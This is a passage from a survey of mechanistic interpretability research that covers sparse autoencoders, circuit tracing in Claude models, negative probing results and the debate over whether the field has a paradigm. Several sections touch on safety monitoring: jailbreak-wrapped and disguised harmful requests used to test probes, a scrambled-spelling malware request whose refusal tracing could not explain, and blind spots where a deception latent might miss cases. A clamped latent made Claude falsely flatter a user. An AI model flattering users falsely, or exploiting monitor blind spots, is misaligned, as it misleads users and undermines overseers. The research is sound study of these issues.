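"Towards Monosemanticity" focuses on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises to 98% for strong activations and falls to 25% for the weakest. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.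 When the researchers gave the model the numbers from one to ten and held the latent at its maximum value, the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated with this one at 0.91.

These effects on output are better evidence than the activating examples. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so it could simply have picked up patterns in the text, but it has no information about how the rest of the model uses those activations. As a control, the group shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the group could make little sense of the others.

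Since the Arabic latent was hand-picked, one member of the team also scored a sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest responses. The group considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

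Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This raised the model's loss 21% as much as zeroing the layer did, so the dictionary "recovered" 79%. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They advised caution with these percentages because they expected the remainder to depend on a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more latents than the last.

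### Labels written by another model

Nobody can examine millions of latents by hand, so researchers adapted a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used to explain neurons. They give a language model snippets of text marked with a latent's activation on each token, and the model writes a short description of the latent. In a fresh session, they give the model only that description and some new text, and it predicts the latent's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

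Bricken and colleagues used Claude for both steps, with 540 predictions per latent, and its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the description to judge which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, and chance was 50%.

A good score shows that a label predicts a latent's activity on text like the test text, but the label can still be wrong about what the latent computes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found such an error in arithmetic, where they could plot a latent's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labelled one latent from ordinary text examples as representing sums that end in 5, but the plot showed that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected such errors to be much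 worse for a concept like refusal, which has many fine gradations and no plot to check against. Olah had raised a different worry, that an auditor who relies on AI to explain AI needs some reason to trust the explainer.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

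Many of the remaining features had recognisable meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages, and also in photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

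To judge such labels, Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating texts for each of four chosen latents, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched the labels well and weak ones less so. In randomly chosen samples, latents again did better than neurons. These tests measure whether the concept is present when the latent fires. The researchers had more trouble measuring whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present, which determines how many cases a safety monitor would catch.

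*Scaling Monosemanticity* also reported steering the model by clamping latents, or holding them at a chosen value. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. With a latent for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum, it congratulated a user on inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", when it would normally have pointed out that the saying is old. Because these values are far outside the latents' normal range, the results are weak evidence about how the model normally works.

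The evidence for the code-error latent is stronger because raising and lowering it both had the expected effect. When the researchers raised it, the model predicted an error message for correct code, and when they pushed it far below zero, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have given if corrected. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping it at twice its maximum made Claude repeat the word and explain that it could not forget.

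Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against concluding much from their presence. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will represent betrayal, whether or not it tends to betray anyone.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in the text. The group estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents. They thought that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did.

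### From latents to circuits

A dictionary does not show how one latent affects another. The path between them usually runs through MLP neurons that switch on and off with the input, so the effect changes from prompt to prompt. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is built like a sparse autoencoder but trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents can stand in for the MLP's neurons.

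Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_d^{k→ℓ} f_k

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, and f_k holds the activities of the latents that read from layer k. Cross-layer transcoders give a simpler description when a model strengthens the same concept layer after layer. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. But the cross-layer version also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other, and the model may actually use that loop.

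To trace a computation, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They swap every MLP for the transcoder's prediction, which gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, its top choice of next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
2. For the prompt they want to explain, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original. The output now matches the original exactly, but only because of these corrections.
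3. They draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. With so much frozen, the direct effect of latent s on latent t is simply f_s · w_{s→t}, where w is a fixed weight for that prompt. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold.
4. They prune the graph to the nodes that most affect the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Finally, they group latents with similar roles by hand.

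A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million latents. To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised the answer, Austin, or worked it out by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph had a path from Dallas latents to Texas latents, and another from the word "capital" to latents that promote naming a capital. Both led to latents that promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

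The researchers then tested this account on the original model, using labels and groups they had fixed beforehand. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model gave the capital of some other state. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs and don't assume that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

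The researchers' interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer are bound to match the graph. For this reason, they treated changes in the model's answers as their most important evidence.

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest started in error nodes.

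When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling to disguise the request, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Such failures matter for safety because transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual inputs, which are also what attackers will try.

Freezing attention also leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent on the token after that letter, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right date. The method also fails to explain induction, in which a model completes a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence, although researchers had already worked out that mechanism in small models with older methods.

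### Shared tools and measures

By 2025, researchers could take up this work without first settling on a basic unit of analysis, since they used latents. They had well-defined problems to work on, including shrinkage, dead latents and the unexplained remainder they called "dark matter". They could compare methods by reconstruction error, the number of latents active per token, the share of the loss recovered and automated labelling scores. They also shared software, including the circuit-tracing tools that Anthropic released as open source. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes the library, which works with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs.

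This period looks much like Kuhn's normal science, and some researchers later called it the field's second wave. But in March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues, who were central to this work, described interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic" and still in search of the right abstractions.

One reason for doubt was that nobody had shown that the shared measures tracked what researchers wanted to know. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no principled way to balance reconstruction against sparsity, or to know whether they had balanced them well. They also tried to reduce shrinkage with a penalty that levels off for strong activations. This improved the measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they did not know why. Later tests found other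 problems, including latents that split or absorb one another's meanings and poor results on practical tasks.

Ameisen and colleagues pointed out that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could compute its outputs differently from the model it imitates. To measure this, they made the same change inside the original model and inside the version corrected for one prompt. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error and better labelling scores but did slightly worse on this test.

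## Results that cast doubt on the explanations, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had devoted much work to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tested whether they were useful for a safety task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

### Detecting harmful requests

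Smith and colleagues trained probes to decide from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, whether a user is asking for something harmful. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, then made both harder to classify. They wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and turned harmful-looking text into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

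The team expected latents to do best on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can learn accidental differences between the two sets of training prompts. A probe restricted to a few latents is less able to do this, and if the latents match the model's own concepts, it should rely on the relevant ones.

The linear probe generalized better than the probes trained on autoencoder latents. It scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single latent fitted even the training data poorly. Probes that used about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also lost relevant information.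 Compared with a linear probe trained on the real activations, one trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not say why their prediction had failed. Gemma might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the dictionary might lack the right latents. They also came to doubt the prediction itself, since an autoencoder can have latents for accidental patterns as easily as for the real signal. Whatever the reason, the result counts against using sparse autoencoders for classification, but not against white-box methods in general, because the linear probe is also a white-box method. However, the probe's success is of limited use to researchers who want explanations, because a linear probe doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

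Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also ran the same comparison on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that latents rarely did better, mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. In their blog summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the final results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had first posted. Smith and colleagues mention one partial exception, a study of biological misuse in which Bricken and other researchers got a slight advantage from latents by taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method did not reliably beat probes that had their own attention mechanism.

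In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 essay explaining its change of direction, the DeepMind team blamed much of its slow progress on its choice of measures. It wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by tracking reconstruction and sparsity instead of proxy tasks. New designs had lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it needed to be or what a lower error would make possible.

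The average automated labelling score was also flawed because it counted every latent equally. Suppose that 98,000 latents in a dictionary of 100,000 each recognise one pair of words, and that the other 2,000 reconstruct the activations in some uninterpretable way. The average score will be excellent, even though the uninterpretable latents do nearly all of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

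Latents were more useful for noticing things nobody had thought to look for. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing such differences helped the linear probes too, so the final comparison understates what the latents contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the official labels of a standard test, because so many of those labels were wrong. However, they got similar results without an autoencoder, for example by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

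Still, training a probe requires labelled examples, so auditors can't train one to detect a problem they haven't thought of. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* continues to recommend sparse autoencoders for finding such problems. An auditor who finds a worrying latent can investigate it with other methods, but learns much less from finding none, because the dictionaries are so incomplete.

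### Latents that split, absorb and vary

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one latent often splits into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to "bank" in every sense. It may split into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks, which is an improvement, or into latents that merely recognise particular words. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured splitting in DeepMind's autoencoders using a simple concept, the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained probes limited to one latent, then two, and so on. If accuracy jumps when the probe gets a second latent, the dictionary has spread the concept over at least two, as it did for L but not for N.

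Absorption is worse for monitoring because a latent that otherwise seems reliable misses some of the cases it should detect. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a second latent, specific to that word, activates instead.

The sparsity penalty favors a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on some S words. Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" by a direction p and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction c, both of length one. The activation for "short" is then p + c. An autoencoder with one latent for p and one for c needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead has the direction (p + c)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The S latent can stay inactive on "short" if its encoder direction is p − c, since (p − c)·(p + c) = 0, and it still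 responds fully to other S words. Reconstruction is equally good in both cases (leaving shrinkage aside), so the dictionary whose S latent misses "short" has the lower training loss.

In the same way, a latent for deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent. The general latent's label would still score well on ordinary text, where such exceptions are rare. Larger dictionaries don't solve the problem, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser ones.

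*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists a related anomaly. Small dictionaries miss features, but the latents in large ones are not "atomic", because researchers can break them down further. No dictionary size therefore yields the basic units people hoped for. The post takes splitting and absorption as signs that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.

According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their latents. Common and clear-cut latents tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. Broader families of related latents may be more consistent. A safety auditor will often care about the rare latents, so a finding that rests on one latent in one autoencoder needs checking with other seeds.

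The blog post *Methodological disaster zone* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Even perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity does not determine a unique set of latents. In the pentagon example, features 1 and 3 together looked exactly like a weaker feature 2. Classical results guarantee a unique set when the directions are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think language models probably can't meet this condition.

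Defenders of the method can point to fixes. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once and seem to have reduced absorption substantially. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work that fine-tunes the language model together with its autoencoder and forces the latents' directions to be perpendicular, which makes the decomposition unique. Because this changes the model, it suits a developer better than an auditor who has to examine a finished system.

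Most of these problems come from training for sparsity, and a different method might avoid them. They would be evidence against ambitious interpretability itself only if models had no natural units for any method to recover. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether models have such units.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that seems to find learned concepts in one must be picking up something else. Bricken and colleagues had compared their trained one-layer model with a random one, and their labelling scores did separate the two. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

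In one study, researchers replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They had a Llama model write labels for 100 latents per autoencoder and use each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. For comparison, they ran the trained models with every occurrence of a token replaced by a new random vector, which removes any link between words and activations.

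The models with scrambled tokens scored close to chance, as expected, but the random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones and had similar reconstruction measures. One likely reason is that text has structure that a random network preserves. Each word produces a fairly consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a latent for it, and a latent for one word is easy to label. Latents from random networks tended to respond to fewer different tokens than those from trained networks, and latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers only in the trained networks.

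The paper's earlier title was "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The new title identifies the metrics as the problem, which is fairer. The experiment shows that a high average labelling score is poor evidence that latents reflect something the model learned. It doesn't show that the latents of trained networks are meaningless. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models, and they cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The experiment also doesn't address evidence from interventions, such as replacing Texas latents with California ones to make Claude answer "Sacramento", because a random network gives no sensible answers to change.

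*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to probes, circuits and causal methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of spots they tested.

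The paper compares probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomised copies of it. If r of the copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (1 + r)/101, so the result is significant at about the 1% level when none of them does. This is a harder test than the usual comparison with guessing:

| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
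|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Layers throughout are better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Coordinates of places, from Pythia-160M | Every layer is far better | The final layers are better |

BERT is a language model from 2018. In the third test, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After random layers had processed these vectors, the figure was still 38%. The trained layers added something, but a good part of the model's "map" was already in the word vectors.

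A probe could still serve as an alarm, because reviews contain words like "terrible" and it can learn to recognise them from almost any consistent encoding. But current practice is wrong to cite the probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment. Researchers can correct this fairly easily, since several of the paper's proposed controls need no retraining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection that better methods will make such controls unnecessary by arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, were statistical controls that researchers introduced one case at a time.

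### Many circuits for one behaviour

A comparison with random networks can expose a false explanation, but it doesn't show which of several equally good explanations is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of a circuit that isn't identifiable. The input is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Circuits containing only A, only B, or both all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Researchers who prefer the smallest circuit would reject the one with both parts, which is the only complete description, and would have no reason to choose A over B.

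In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the field's usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The group ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answers every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical operation such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 interpretations that fitted each circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

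The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry out its steps. A network could compute XOR in more than one way, such as checking for "either but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they patched the same intermediate step in the algorithm and in the network, and checked that their outputs still matched. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

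When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These totals overstate the disagreement. With only six hidden neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a rival explanation. XOR also has just four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so the tests have few cases on which to distinguish explanations. Networks that had to learn up to four operations at once had fewer valid explanations. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects this should show why. The GPT-2 name-completion task gives some reason for concern, because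 a circuit half the size of the published one matched the full model better.

One reply is that explanations needn't be unique as long as they help people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, citing the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. The analogy is less reassuring for safety, because two circuits that give the same outputs on the test prompts may give different outputs on an untried prompt, while the two versions of mechanics always make the same predictions.

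The other reply is to test the network with more interventions. In the example with A and B, an experimenter can force A to 1. The output then becomes 1 even when X is 0, which the B-only circuit does not predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, which leaves the correct description. But in a large network, parts may back each other up only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. So far, non-identifiability is a problem for the standard tests for circuits. It would also be a problem for the aim of finding one complete account if no practical set of tests could single one out.

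### Three accounts of one small network

Researchers met this difficulty in a network that should have been easy to explain. The network has one hidden layer. It receives two rearrangements of five cards, x and y, and has to output the single rearrangement, xy, that is equivalent to carrying out one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form a group that mathematicians call S₅. There are therefore only 14,400 possible inputs, and the right answer to each is known.

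Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such a network turns each rearrangement x into a matrix ρ(x), because multiplying these matrices has the same effect as combining the rearrangements: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In their account, the network then scores each candidate answer z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on that matrix's diagonal, which is largest when z = xy. They gave four lines of evidence for this but did not determine how the neurons multiply the matrices.

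Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023, published 2024) and gave a different account. They argue that each neuron handles a class of rearrangements, such as all those that move card a to place b. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the combination belongs to the class. Otherwise, it fires and raises the scores of answers outside the class. They warned researchers to treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until it has been thoroughly tested.

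That warning soon applied to their own account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, which they revised in January 2025, found that both groups had described single neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. The matrices move a small set of vectors around among themselves. In the main example for S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and a set of neurons computes

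score(z) = − Σ_{b,b′} [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′] · ReLU(a · (b − b′))

where b and b′ each run over the five vectors and a is a fixed vector. If z is the right answer, the matrix in the brackets leaves every vector where it is, so the bracket is just b · b′. For vectors of length one, that is −¼ whenever b and b′ differ. When they are the same, the ReLU is zero and the term disappears. Every remaining term therefore raises the score or leaves it unchanged. A wrong z moves some vectors onto others, so some of the brackets become 1 and pull the score down.

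This account also explained why the networks in the 2023 paper learned one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same dimension. Wu and colleagues showed that a minimal circuit takes 25 neurons for the first set and 100 for the second.

The researchers tested their explanation by trying to turn it into a proof of the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated, for each input, how far its score for the right answer was ahead of the next highest score. Then they calculated how much the real network's lead could differ from this. If the idealised lead is 5 and the real one can differ by at most 3, the real network must get that input right. Counting such inputs gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation should make this faster than running the network on every input, and theirs did, taking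 0.75 seconds on average instead of 2.20.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and inspection showed that many of these did not match the explanation, for instance because some of the pairs of vectors were missing. A proof based on the 2024 account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks.

Stander and colleagues had tested their account with causal interventions, the field's usual standard of evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still supported it. The case therefore counts against accepting an explanation because interventions agree with it. It counts less against the aim of full explanation, since the third account keeps what was right in the first two. Wu and colleagues also partly defend the 2024 account, noting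 that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

Even so, three research groups have a verified explanation for only about half of these networks, which have one hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians understand completely. The proofs do bound failure across all possible inputs, which the most demanding safety claims require. But anyone could check this bound by running all 14,400 inputs, and "correct" had an exact definition, while a language model has too many possible inputs to run and no such definition.

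## The argument over whether the field has a paradigm, 2024 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers a common method, but many still called the field pre-paradigmatic. Bereska and Gavves saw a sign of this in the field's central term, "feature", which they called elusive. They define a feature as a unit of a network's representation that has no simpler, independent parts, whereas Olah and colleagues had defined it in 2020 as any function that turns the input into a single number. Every neuron fits the 2020 definition, and so does a random direction. Perhaps no autoencoder latent fits Bereska and Gavves's definition, since larger dictionaries keep splitting latents. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn consider it an open question whether thinking of models in terms of features makes sense at all.

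Other researchers make the weaker claim that the field has paradigms but no good ones. The mathematical description of a transformer's heads and residual stream, for example, is rigorous and applies to every transformer. But it is too low-level to explain much of a model's behavior, just as chemistry explains little about what an animal is trying to do. The idea that models represent features as linear directions is closer to the right level, but it is hard to refute. If a researcher looks for a concept's direction and finds none, the dataset or the model could be at fault, or the concept might not be one of the model's features.

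### The microprocessor experiment

An experiment from neuroscience shows what can go wrong when researchers have plenty of data but no good theory. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscientific methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's early game console. Other people had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of its roughly 3,500 transistors. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

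In one experiment they copied the lesion study, in which neuroscientists infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. They held one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for exactly one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

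Each transistor on the chip belongs to a simple, general-purpose part, such as a circuit that adds two binary digits. Any program can use these parts, so no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. If Donkey Kong were the only game that needed a certain addition before its first frame, disabling the adder would stop only Donkey Kong. The result would be correct and repeatable, but it would depend more on the choice of games than on what the adder's transistors do.

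Other methods misled in similar ways. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also broke down the whole chip's activity into a sum of six patterns, much as a sparse autoencoder breaks down activations. Some of these patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Labeling the patterns by these signals was correct but explained little about how the chip processes information.

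An ablation experiment on a language model is also a lesion study, so an attention head that matters for one set of prompts need not be specialised for them. Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come close to this with activation patching, which compares prompts that differ in only one respect.

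Their other suggestion is harder to act on. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent of an adder would be in a language model, which is much of what people mean when they say interpretability lacks a paradigm.

### Sharkey's reply

In June 2025 Lee Sharkey, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field has had a paradigm all along. He counts as a paradigm any distinct set of concepts, methods and standards for what makes a legitimate contribution. On his account, interpretability took nearly all of these from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units represent and compute things. The inherited concepts include the idea that networks represent things in the first place, and that one representation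 can spread over many neurons. Sharkey also finds precedents for the methods and even for typical results:

| Mechanistic interpretability | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|
| Collecting the inputs that most excite a neuron | Hubel and Wiesel's work on single neurons, 1959 |
| Ablation and other interventions | Burning or cooling brain tissue, or stimulating neurons with light |
| Features that overlap as linear directions | Smolensky's work on linear representation, 1990 |
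| Sparse autoencoders | Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, 1996 |
| A "Donald Trump neuron" in an artificial network, 2021 | A "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain, 2005 |

He thinks this inheritance from computational neuroscience is unfortunate, because that field has made rather slow progress in understanding brains. But a field can have a paradigm that its researchers are unhappy with.

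Sharkey describes smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within this one. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers needed only to show that a network contained interpretable structure. Polysemantic neurons brought on a crisis, which began to end with the toy models of 2022. Sparse autoencoders then became the main method of a second wave, which studied directions instead of neurons. The second wave accumulated its own anomalies, such as latents that split and absorb one another, and Sharkey thinks the DeepMind team's negative results of March 2025 finally brought on another crisis. Work can continue during a crisis in his sense, and some researchers can still have faith in the approach. He counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as real progress within the second wave. He hopes a third wave will grow out of parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its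 activations, but he says explicitly that this wave has not begun.

Later events fit Sharkey's diagnosis of a crisis fairly well. The DeepMind team changed direction in December 2025. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) described a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions for particular cases. Kuhn expected researchers in a crisis to disagree about fundamentals, but he expected the same of researchers who have never had a paradigm, so the disagreement alone cannot show which state the field is in. Sharkey's diagnosis also requires an earlier period of agreement, and the years from 2023 to early 2025, when sparse autoencoders dominated, are a reasonable candidate.

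Sharkey's claim that the field inherited its paradigm from neuroscience is harder to defend. He notes that neuroscientists had reported neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998, and had used sparse coding since 1996. If interpretability researchers had been working within that paradigm, they would have recognised polysemantic neurons as familiar and known to try sparse coding. Instead they made little progress on the problem for several years. Sharkey calls this a "curious deviation" from the paradigm, but it could equally be that the field had borrowed only some of neuroscience's ideas.

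Sharkey also concedes that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic depends on which larger field one puts it in, a choice he considers subjective. As a branch of machine learning, he writes, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because its researchers have had to fight for recognition and for an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. They are now winning recognition. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the subject at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. A count of papers cannot measure whether researchers agree on those facts, concepts and practices.

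### Replies to Sharkey

Some readers doubted that the parallels with neuroscience prove much. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that the shared ideas date from roughly the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were much less separate, so it is a stretch to credit them to neuroscience. Nearly every science also does experiments by turning something up or down to see what happens. The same reader found a few narrower parallels more convincing, such as compressing activity into a few dimensions and looking for cycles.

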